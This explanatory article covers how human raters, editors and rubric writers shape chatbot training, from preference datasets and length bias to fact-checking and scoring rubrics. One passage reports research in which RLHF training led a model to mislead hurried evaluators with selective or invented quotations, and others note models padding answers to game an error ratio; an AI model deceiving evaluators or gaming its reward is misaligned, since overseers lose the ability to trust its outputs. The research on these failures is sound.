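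Very similar pairs have a drawback, because this method rewards only the gap between the two answers. Suppose training makes Edited A half as likely as before and Draft A a hundredth as likely. With b again set to 0.1, the gap grows by 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39. The training objective improves even though the model has become less likely to write the good answer. CH-Wang and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation could fail catastrophically on pairs that differed by a single repair, and got better results from a variant designed for similar answers. Meta added a term to its training that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely.

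Meta used its three-way rankings to train the reward model. It dropped comparisons in which raters marked the winner as slightly or marginally better, so a rater's choice between two nearly equal drafts often had no effect on training.

### Collections of comments and edits

HelpSteer3 is among the largest public collections of this kind. Nvidia recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries through two vendors, Scale AI and the translation company Translated. Three to five raters each wrote a comment of 50 to 250 words on each answer. The researchers kept the three comments that agreed most about how helpful the answer was and sent them to a separate group of workers, who edited the answer and summarised their changes.

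| Type of prompt | Answers with comments | Answers with edits | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, in English | 37,276 | 4,848 | +34 characters |
| Science and mathematics, in English | 9,836 | 1,196 | −28 characters |
| Programming | 18,404 | 3,548 | +782 characters |
| Thirteen other languages | 16,126 | 4,869 | −91 characters |

In one example, a user typed only "Tourism marriage", and a model replied with eight points about destination weddings. One rater thought the point about "unique experiences" was too generic to deserve its own entry. The edit that Nvidia accepted removed that point and changed nothing else of substance. The edit it rejected also removed a point about local economies and added a paragraph on marriage law, though no rater had asked for either change.

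Early in the project, editors often ignored the comments. Their unrequested edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting text is easier than writing it. When they examined disagreements, they found that commenters were right much more often than editors. An editor who acknowledges a serious fault has to fix it, while a commenter only has to point it out. Nvidia later used the bad edits as rejected answers in training.

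The researchers trained one model to write comments and another to make edits, and used the two to revise a chatbot's answers before delivering them. At first, the editing model returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged. Human editors keep most of a draft, so a model trained to predict their words can do well by copying. The researchers fixed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scored good edits above both bad edits and unchanged copies.

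The revisions raised the score of Nvidia's own chatbot from 85.0 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which another model judges the answers, but this gain is within the margin of error. With many more drafts and comments per prompt, and a better model to choose the final answer, the score reached 92.7. In a small test with human judges, revised answers were better on 16 prompts (mostly only slightly), worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

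The comments seem to matter most on hard prompts. An editing model trained without them scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, slightly below the chatbot's unrevised answers, although it did well on a test with easier questions.

A much smaller collection had a clearer effect on the judgement of prose. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) argued for using edits to align AI writing with human taste, for instance by cutting clichés and unnecessary flourishes. Its collection holds 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by models, each with an expert's edited version. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, the best reward model matched human verdicts 74 per cent of the time, while leading chatbots of the time did little better than chance. One chatbot rated its own paragraph above a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel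 laureate in literature.

Ordinary users also edit chatbots' drafts without pay, for example before sending an email. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) examines how to train on such edits as demonstrations, preference pairs and rewards. In its experiments, a language model simulated the users, some of whom corrected every fault while others corrected only a few. Partly corrected texts, which hurried raters also produce, are less reliable as demonstrations because a model that imitates them also learns the remaining faults.

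By 2026, some projects used a language model for the final polishing. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote or approved the preferred answers, which the researchers paired with model answers that the experts had rejected. A language model then corrected small problems in grammar, formatting and style, and translated items so that all were available in both Arabic and English.

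### Grading grammar, tone and layout

Raters can also grade an answer's language without changing it. The most detailed public instructions come from another Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40,476 comparisons. Raters first give each answer a score from 1 to 5 on five scales:

| Scale | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | Entirely wrong | Partly right | Entirely right, with nothing missing |
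| Coherence and clarity | Incomprehensible | A little unclear or repetitive | Clear throughout |
| Complexity of language | A child under six could follow it | A school leaver could follow it | It takes postgraduate knowledge |
| Length | As short as possible | Adequate | Very long or wordy |
| Overall helpfulness | Useless | Partly misses the goal | Does exactly what the user wanted |

The scales for complexity and length describe an answer but do not measure its quality. Raters judge length relative to the question, so two answers with the same number of words can get different scores. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question scores 1, but a "yes" that also restates the question and adds an explanation counts as verbose.

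Grammar has little effect on how raters rank answers. They can tick a box for awkward phrasing, but they should ignore small errors and typos unless two answers seem otherwise equal or the errors make the text hard to read. Raters do not score tone separately, though an unexplained change of style during a conversation lowers an answer's clarity score. In OpenAI's Project Lily, by contrast, tone is one of the main things raters judge.

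Following instructions matters more than any of these. If a user asks for a table and gets a bulleted list, the rater must treat this as a failure to do the task, which is more serious than untidy formatting. When raters compare two answers for correctness, they first consider which one does everything the user asked, and then which has fewer factual errors. Length should normally have no direct effect on the ranking, but if two answers are tied, the rater should slightly prefer the shorter one.

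### Why vendors recruit writers, and how other languages differ

Raters also have to write well. Nvidia's raters had to justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They had to use complete sentences and avoid grammatical errors, lists and the first person. For an earlier model, Meta tested candidate raters on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The candidates also wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff judged whether these were good enough to use.

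Journalists already have most of these skills. A spokesperson for Scale AI told Nieman Lab that journalists make good general contributors largely because they write well and understand what they read. Several vendors' job advertisements list journalists, editors, copy editors and technical writers as preferred candidates. Journalists are also available, since the American news industry cut nearly 5,000 jobs in 2024.

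Vendors also look for journalists who speak languages less common in training data. Nieman Lab found advertisements for speakers of Thai, Dutch, Hindi and Swedish. Meta collected only 2.4 per cent of Llama 3's non-English demonstrations from linguists and native speakers. Most of the rest came from existing language datasets, translated reasoning problems and answers the model had written. Raters also need drafts good enough to be worth comparing, so Meta trained a separate version of the model on mostly non-English text and used its drafts to collect their judgements until the main model was ready.

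Raters working in languages other than English also have to check whether the model replied in the right language. Under Nvidia's guideline, a Japanese answer to a Chinese question loses four points for clarity, but an English answer loses only two, on the assumption that the user also speaks English. In HelpSteer3, raters had to write their comments in English whatever the language of the answer. A rater who found a Korean letter to an employer too familiar would therefore have to explain in English a distinction of formality that English barely makes.

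Raters working in other languages were also more likely than those working in English to call one answer only slightly better rather than give a firm verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have been easier, or that the two vendors may have trained their workers differently. If training is the reason, the strength of a preference depends partly on which vendor trained the rater.

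### When length and layout win

Raters don't always ignore length when told to. Wang and colleagues searched the short explanations that accompanied the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference and found words such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough" in 31 per cent of them, although length should rarely affect the ranking. These words don't prove bias, since a detailed answer may be better because it includes something the user needs.

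The guideline gives considerable weight to layout. Raters should call one answer "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or if it has a major advantage in readability and formatting. Correctness has priority when the two conflict, but a rater who misses an error can still give the tidier answer the highest rating allowed.

Training can then exaggerate the preference. The researchers asked a Llama model for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. Before training, the model supplied a tune and three short paragraphs of explanation. After reinforcement learning with a reward model built from the English comparisons, it added headings, an introduction to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composers. The longer answer correctly said that A2 is a quarter note but wrongly called A4, which lasts twice as long, a whole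 note. A version trained on the comparisons in other languages gave a short answer. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates how an answer can look more thorough while becoming less reliable.

The effect is hard to measure because longer answers are sometimes better. When Nvidia used its editing system on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, the answers became 48 per cent longer. The model's score on the Arena Hard test, which did not correct for length here, rose from 47.5 to 76.2. Its score on AlpacaEval, which did correct for length, fell from 55.9 to 54.1, within the margin of error. Length may explain part of the difference between the two results, but Arena Hard has harder prompts, which leave more room for improvement, and Nvidia's own chatbot gained more on AlpacaEval than on Arena Hard.

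Longer answers do not always score higher. When Nvidia's chatbot commented on and edited its own answers without special training, the answers became 63 per cent longer, but its Arena Hard score barely changed, falling from 85.0 to 84.6.

A common correction is to estimate how much length helps an answer win, then remove that advantage. In the Bradley-Terry model this means adding a term for length:

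log-odds that A beats B = difference in quality + c × difference in length

The number c comes from a large set of comparisons. Suppose an extra 200 words multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60 per cent. If a chatbot's answers are 200 words longer than its rival's and it wins 65 per cent of comparisons, its odds are about 1.86 to 1. Dividing by 1.5 gives 1.24 to 1, so with answers of equal length it would win about 55 per cent.

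A penalty on length would count against useful detail as well as padding. Programming answers in HelpSteer3 grew by an average of 782 characters when people edited them, and Wang and colleagues think this was probably because editors added explanations and covered cases the draft had missed. Lambert still considers biases towards length and formatting easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, presumably because a program can count words and bullet points.

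### How a house style spreads

Labs can also remove verbal habits from the training data directly. In the early rounds of training Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in its data and filtered them out with simple rules. It also limited the share of examples containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize".

Such habits spread easily because most of Llama 3's training data came from models. Meta generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best one for training the next version. If 30 per cent of a model's answers contain a bulleted list, the chance that at least one of ten answers has a list is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. A reward model that scored answers only on whether they had a list would therefore almost always select one that did. Real reward models score many qualities, but even a mild preference for lists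 can grow as each version is trained on the previous version's selected answers. Letting a model polish experts' answers could have a similar effect, since it may replace their different ways of writing with its own.

The standard also depends on where raters live. Nvidia's first two collections, *HelpSteer* (2023) with about 200 raters and *HelpSteer2* (2024) with about 1,000, used only raters based in the United States. For the general English part of HelpSteer3-Preference, 88 per cent of raters were in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Under 3 per cent were in India and none were in Nigeria, although both countries have many English speakers. A different group edited HelpSteer3's general answers, and 44 per cent of them were in Mexico and 40 per cent in the United States.

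The guideline has no rule on regional usage, which leaves raters a lot of discretion over unfamiliar varieties of English. A rater in Ohio who reads an offer to "prepone" a meeting (ordinary Indian English for moving it earlier) could reasonably tick the box for awkward phrasing. Where raters live does not, however, show how they mark unfamiliar varieties. Vendors do recognise regional differences in other languages. Nieman Lab found advertisements for "Spanish (Mexico)" and "French (Canada)", while English-speaking journalists tended to qualify for more general jobs.

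## Fact-checking answers and correcting hallucinations

A rater can judge an answer's tone by reading it, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether it is true, so fact-checking is slower than grading language. Raters can also easily skip it without anyone noticing, because chatbots usually write false sentences as fluently as true ones.

### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose a user asks about the Forth Bridge in Scotland and a chatbot writes:

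"The Forth Bridge, one of Scotland's finest sights, opened in 1890. It carries cars across the Firth of Forth. Fifty-seven men died building it, and its first painters earned extra pay in winter."

The rater first splits the answer into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself. The last sentence contains two, and a source might confirm one but not the other. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so "It carries cars" becomes "The Forth Bridge carries cars". The rater sets aside anything that needs no check, such as an opinion, and searches for sources on the rest. The results might look like this:

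| Claim | What the rater finds | Verdict | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is one of Scotland's finest sights | Nothing to look up | Needs no check | None |
| It opened in 1890 | Histories of the bridge agree | Supported | None |
| It carries cars | It carries trains, and cars use a separate bridge | Contradicted | "It carries trains" |
| Fifty-seven men died building it | Older accounts give 57, later research 73 | Disputed | Give both figures |
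| Its first painters earned extra pay in winter | No source either way | Unverifiable | Delete the claim |

The claim about the painters may be true, since many true things are never published online. It still counts as a hallucination if the chatbot had no source for it, and a reader can't distinguish it from the claim about the opening date. A rater who only scores the answer would lower the rating instead of making these corrections.

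*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Google DeepMind's researchers set a similar task. People judged single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and could search the web. They marked each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source, or said that they could not judge it confidently. When the researchers calculated accuracy, they counted unsupported and disputed sentences as inaccurate, along with those that needed no source, such as harmless opinions.

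Even a careful check can fail. The rater may find a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake, and chatbots wrote some of these pages. Checking claims one by one also misses omissions, such as a dangerous side effect left out of an otherwise correct list of a medicine's side effects.

### How a verdict reaches training

A preference pair contains much less information than the table above. Suppose a second draft said the Forth Bridge was in Wales and opened in 1980. A rater would rightly prefer the first draft. Direct preference optimisation would then make the whole first draft more likely relative to the second, including the false sentence about cars, because the label does not separate that sentence from the true one before it. An answer with 25 claims has 2^25 possible patterns of true and false, or about 33.6 million, while a choice between two answers has only two possible results.

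Given many thousands of comparisons, a reward model could in principle learn that answers with false claims tend to lose. But raters would have to notice the false claims fairly consistently, and the reward model would need some way to detect them in new answers. An ordinary reward model cannot search the web and has only what it learned from its training text, so it may give a high score to a false claim that resembles a true one.

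Labs can use the verdicts more directly, either by training on the corrected answer or by turning the verdicts into a score. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), a paper on reward models, includes instructions for a language model that checks an answer against reference material, sentence by sentence. It must mark even slight or suspected factual errors and disregard style, structure and missing content. It then calculates:

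error ratio = sentences with an error ÷ all sentences

The answer about the bridge has three sentences, so its ratio is one third if the checker marks only the sentence about cars, and two thirds if it also marks the doubtful claims about the deaths and the painters.

A chatbot could lower this ratio without becoming more accurate. An answer with two false sentences out of ten scores 0.2, and adding ten true but pointless sentences lowers the score to 0.1. Counting errors instead of dividing by length would remove the reward for padding, but an answer that gives no information would then get a perfect score. A lab that trains a chatbot to make fewer factual errors therefore also has to reward useful answers.

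*Style Over Substance* (2023) proposed separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, because its judges had preferred factually wrong answers to ones that were short or ungrammatical. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Separate ratings made GPT-4 a better judge, especially of accuracy, but they are less certain to help a person who doesn't look anything up.

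### Time and expertise

Suppose a rater has 15 minutes to fact-check a 500-word answer that contains 25 claims. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes about two minutes. The remaining 13 minutes allow 31 seconds for each claim, in which the rater has to search, open a page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. With 30 minutes, the rater would have 67 seconds for each claim.

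People seem to need much longer. In the first of Jain and colleagues' experiments, participants worked without help and judged about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2 minutes 23 seconds. Even at that pace, only 75.1 per cent of their verdicts were right. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that finds people for research, and did not select them for skill at fact-checking.

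When a rater cannot check every claim, it is sensible to start with the most consequential ones, such as the dose of a medicine. The hallucinations most likely to mislead a user look ordinary, so the natural habit of checking whatever looks suspicious works badly.

Raters have complained about their deadlines for years. In 2023, workers at two companies that supplied raters for Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, described their pace of work to Bloomberg, and Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarised it as "breakneck". *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87 per cent reported regularly getting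 tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to answer a union's survey, but the complaint about time fits the pace that Google DeepMind measured.

More time does not help much if the rater cannot understand the subject. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on new instructions for raters at GlobalLogic, a vendor whose workers evaluate Gemini's answers. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new instructions told them not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor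 objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also assess style and format, which they can do without knowing the subject. It added that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. This is a fair defence of asking non-specialists about layout, but a weaker one for accuracy, where much depends on what Google does with the rater's note. If the note stays attached, an analyst can leave the rating out of any measure of medical accuracy. Without it, a high rating for a neat, confident answer about heart disease may count as evidence of accuracy, even though the rater could not have spotted a mistake. On Google's account, the mistake would then distort its measure of Gemini's quality rather than train Gemini directly.

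### What raters miss

Anthropic's researchers did not expect their raters to check many facts in 2022 and, unsurprisingly, errors got through. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by contrast, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for a list of faults in chatbots' answers and explicitly told them to use Wikipedia or Google to find factual errors. The researchers had used hidden instructions to make some of the answers sound cautious and uncertain, and others authoritative and persuasive. They then checked a sample themselves.

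| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unaltered | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out answers in which the chatbot refused the request. Assertive answers had the highest error rate when the researchers checked them and the lowest when the crowdworkers did. Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, and acknowledged that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the small sample cannot explain an elevenfold difference.

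The crowdworkers probably did little searching. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay in every experiment was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers, check for seven kinds of fault and give overall scores.

The crowdworkers also let their judgement of an answer's relevance affect their judgement of its accuracy. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual errors, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A separate accuracy rating may therefore still reflect a general impression of the answer.

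A second group of crowdworkers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. A refusal to answer lowered this score most, while factual errors had much less effect. Assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. People who had to look for specific errors before giving an overall score took those errors into account more than people who gave only the score.

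In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards whatever human judges approve. A model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

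RLHF raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers by 6 to 9 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented quotations. In a similar test on computer programs, with a ten-minute limit, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little gain in correctness.

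Later work has weakened the case that ordinary RLHF caused this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes serious faults in the original study's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all. The model being trained often could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so it could reward only a plausible argument.

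Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model in one of the three set-ups, using full passages and a newer model that could handle them. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they still consider the danger plausible. The original finding that capable readers in a hurry accept many well-argued wrong answers still stands, but the study is no longer good evidence that a properly built training process would produce more of them.

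Raters also miss errors when the source is short and in front of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked DeFacto, a collection of summaries in which people had already marked the factual errors. The study used a language model to flag as many further errors as possible, and annotators rejected the false alarms. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had judged consistent with their source, 128 contained at least one inconsistency. Two people who separately reviewed 150 of the examples agreed on 88 per cent, so most of the new errors were probably real. The annotators could not determine whether some of the model's suggestions were errors.

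### Quotations and critiques as aids

Raters spend much of their time searching, so one remedy is to have the chatbot supply its sources. OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, copied passages and wrote an answer with references to them. Raters could judge accuracy mainly by checking whether the passages supported the answer. In 56 per cent of comparisons, they preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browsing tool. OpenAI's researchers warned that a more capable model might pick sources because people would find them convincing, even if other evidence contradicted them.

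DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, attached an exact quotation to each answer. Raters found its answers plausible and supported by the quotation for 80 per cent of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67 per cent of a set from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and supported the answer with a genuine quotation of the company's slogan.

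A model can also help raters by writing critiques that point out possible faults for them to confirm. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who read model-written critiques of a summary noticed about 50 per cent more flaws than people who worked without them. But the models could often classify a summary as flawed without writing a critique that identified the flaw, so raters were not told about every flaw the models could detect.

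OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, applied the idea to computer code. It was better than individual people at finding faults, but Jain and colleagues point out that a person working with CriticGPT did no better overall than CriticGPT alone. Critiques that covered more of the real faults also tended to contain more imaginary ones. A person could remove some of the imaginary faults but might also reject a real one.

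Quotations and critiques can both mislead a rater who trusts them too much, and Jain and colleagues tested how to prevent this. They trained a model to check facts much as a person would. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects exact quotations, explains its reasoning, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as a measure of the model's confidence.

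Raters then saw different parts of this output for the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. One group worked without help. The table gives the raters' accuracy when the checking model's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What the raters saw | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
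| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Seeing the full output helped raters most when it was right, but also hurt them most when it was wrong. They followed its mistakes despite several warnings from the researchers that it could be misleading. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped them less but didn't hurt them when the model was wrong, possibly because a model can find a useful page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

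The researchers also tried a debate, showing raters one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The raters did no better or worse than without help, regardless of the model's own verdict, and may have ignored the arguments.

In a later round with the same pool of people, raters working without help were right about 82.7 per cent of all sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the model's full output with its confidence now made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. The raters had also slowed to an average of 13 sentences an hour across the later experiments, so extra care may also have contributed.

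### Dividing the work between people and models

By 2025, a model that could search the web was better than a typical rater at this kind of check. Jain and colleagues compared several arrangements on 1,918 sentences:

| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| The majority of several raters | 80.6% |
| The checking model | 87.7% |
| The model, with raters taking its 280 least confident sentences | 89.3% |
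| The same, with raters seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Raters still helped because they were more accurate than the model on sentences where the model's confidence was low. On the 280 difficult sentences, the model was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the majority of unassisted raters. When raters were shown quotations, their majority was right 84.5 per cent of the time. Having people judge only 15 per cent of the sentences raised accuracy across the whole set by nearly four percentage points.

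The model alone judged the other 1,638 sentences and was right about roughly 92 per cent of them. Its 125 or so mistakes made up about three quarters of all the mistakes that remained under the best arrangement. Better raters could not have corrected them, because the model was confident in its verdicts and no rater saw the sentences.

An accuracy of 91.3 per cent per sentence means a lower accuracy for whole answers. If mistakes were independent, the chance of judging every sentence of a ten-sentence answer correctly would be 0.913^10, or about 40 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the model alone and 6 per cent for a single rater in the first round. These figures are rough, because mistakes probably cluster in difficult answers. A judgement also counted as correct if it matched that of another group of human checkers, whose work the researchers considered high in quality but who presumably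 made some mistakes too.

When an AI model checks chatbot answers, a human rater's verdict can affect many more answers than the rater reads, because it can help train or test that model. Jain and colleagues say it is current practice to use human input to train AI raters and human judgements to evaluate them.

### How far raters explain the fall in hallucinations

The clearest early evidence that human data can reduce hallucinations comes from InstructGPT, which could not search the web. On tasks where the answer should come only from a text in the prompt, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found invented details in 21 per cent of its outputs, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. A version trained only to imitate the raters' demonstrations made things up less often than the version that also went through reinforcement learning, but raters preferred the reinforcement learning version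 overall. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that factual errors have little influence on overall scores. It also suggests that careful demonstrations improved accuracy more than comparisons did in InstructGPT.

Raters cannot correct every fact a chatbot might get wrong. Correcting a sentence about the Forth Bridge, for example, teaches the model about that bridge and perhaps a little about bridges in general. Corrections could even do harm. If a model repeatedly imitates corrections containing facts it has no other evidence for, it may learn to state such details whether or not it has any basis for them.

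Corrections are more likely to carry over to new questions when they teach a habit, such as staying within a supplied text, quoting a source or admitting uncertainty. For example, when GopherCite declined the one-third of questions on which its answers seemed least reliable, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80 to 90 per cent on Google questions and from 67 to 80 per cent on Reddit questions. Declining questions did not improve the answers themselves. Out of 100 Google questions, GopherCite would have given about 7 bad answers instead of 20, but also about 60 good answers instead of 80.

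Search tools can supply facts that were missing from the training text or have changed since. This matters for subjects such as elections, where a rater's correct answer about a registration deadline may be wrong by the next vote. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study of how current chatbots handle voting questions before the American midterm elections. The study found nearly a third of their answers incomplete or outdated.

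It is not possible to give each method a percentage of the credit, because that would require training the same model with and without rater corrections, search and the other changes, and because the methods depend on one another. For example, WebGPT learned to search by imitating people who used its browser, then learned from raters' comparisons which answers and quotations to prefer. Raters have probably contributed more to how chatbots handle uncertainty and sources than to how many facts they get right. Some of the raters' influence now comes through the checking models they help to train.

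## Writing scoring rubrics and passing the scoring to models

A lab can test a program by running it, and proof-checking software can confirm every step of a mathematical proof. Automatic checks like these provide a verifiable reward, a training signal that needs no human judge. A model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass. No software can check a legal memo or a lesson plan in this way, because two good memos may have almost no sentences in common and a memo may be bad even if everything in it is true.

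For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. He reports that training on graded answers had made chatbots fluent but still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because models could test their own code. AI companies then set out to build tests for other kinds of work, and together have paid professionals billions of dollars to write the criteria. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing a bar exam.

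A rater who compares two legal memos has to decide what matters in a memo and then check which one does it better. A rubric separates these jobs. A lawyer writes down what matters once, and a cheaper checker, now usually a model, can then check any number of memos against the list.

Rubrics can also help where an automatic check exists. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't test the reasoning, so a model can earn full marks with a lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics that take points off for spurious steps on the way to a correct answer.

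### Rubrics, golden answers and stumpers

Suppose a vendor hires a teacher to improve a model's lesson plans. She writes a prompt, such as a request for a 45-minute lesson on comparing fractions for nine-year-olds. She then lists what a good plan must contain and avoid, and assigns points to each item. She may also write a "golden answer" that would earn full marks. Some workers Dzieza interviewed also explain each step that led them to the golden answer, as if the chatbot were thinking aloud. Labs use these "reasoning traces" to show a model how to approach similar tasks.

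Some workers write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to grade answers. A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya wrote prompts, ideal answers and checklists for the vendor Mercor. Each task took her several hours and then went to another group for review. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors using detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs.

Labs sometimes want rubrics only for "stumpers", the workers' name for prompts that the lab's model can't yet handle. If every answer to a prompt gets full marks, the model learns nothing, because training has no better answer to favour. The same is true if every answer scores zero, so the most useful stumper is one that the model sometimes gets partly right.

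Finding a task that a model fails takes patience, because models fail at unexpected things. Dzieza gives the example of a model that can solve advanced physics questions but tells a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. Such failures are also getting harder to find. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he struggled to submit even one, because the model could find the right paper on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, reports the same difficulty among experts in other fields.

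The most elaborate projects simulate a workplace. Mercor gives a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers its own email accounts, calendars and chat, and asks them to produce a hundred or more documents for a fictional project, such as a mining company deciding whether to move into data centres. A second team looks for tasks in this material that the model fails, then writes rubrics and golden answers for them. Writing a memo from a short prompt tests what a model knows about memos, but a simulated office also tests whether it can find the relevant spreadsheet among a hundred files and notice that a later email contradicts it.

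### How points become a score

The teacher's rubric might look like this, with one model's plan scored against it:

| Criterion | Points | Does it apply? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils compare fractions with different denominators | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| The teacher checks at the end who has understood | 3 | No | 0 |
| The activities fit into 45 minutes | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The plan states that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction | −4 | Yes | −4 |

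The plan scores 5 + 2 − 4 = 3. The three things it ought to contain are worth 10 in total, so it gets 3 out of 10. Many teachers would give no marks to a lesson that teaches children something false. If whoever wrote this rubric agreed, she would need a penalty of at least 7. The points therefore depend on professional judgement as much as the criteria do.

Some researchers instead award the 4 points for avoiding the mistake. The maximum becomes 14 and this plan gets 7, or 50 per cent instead of 30. A blank page gets 4 out of 14 because it contains no false statement. The two methods always rank answers to the same prompt in the same order, but their percentages can't be compared.

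OpenAI used the first method for HealthBench, a large public set of medical rubrics that it released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries worked on 5,000 conversations. They wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

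In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their own company's medical assistant, and one example shows how severe the scoring can be. A clinician describes a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes off 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't say to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call for help would have raised the score to 17. Counting the same omission twice seems defensible in an emergency, but a rubric writer who did so by accident would distort the score.

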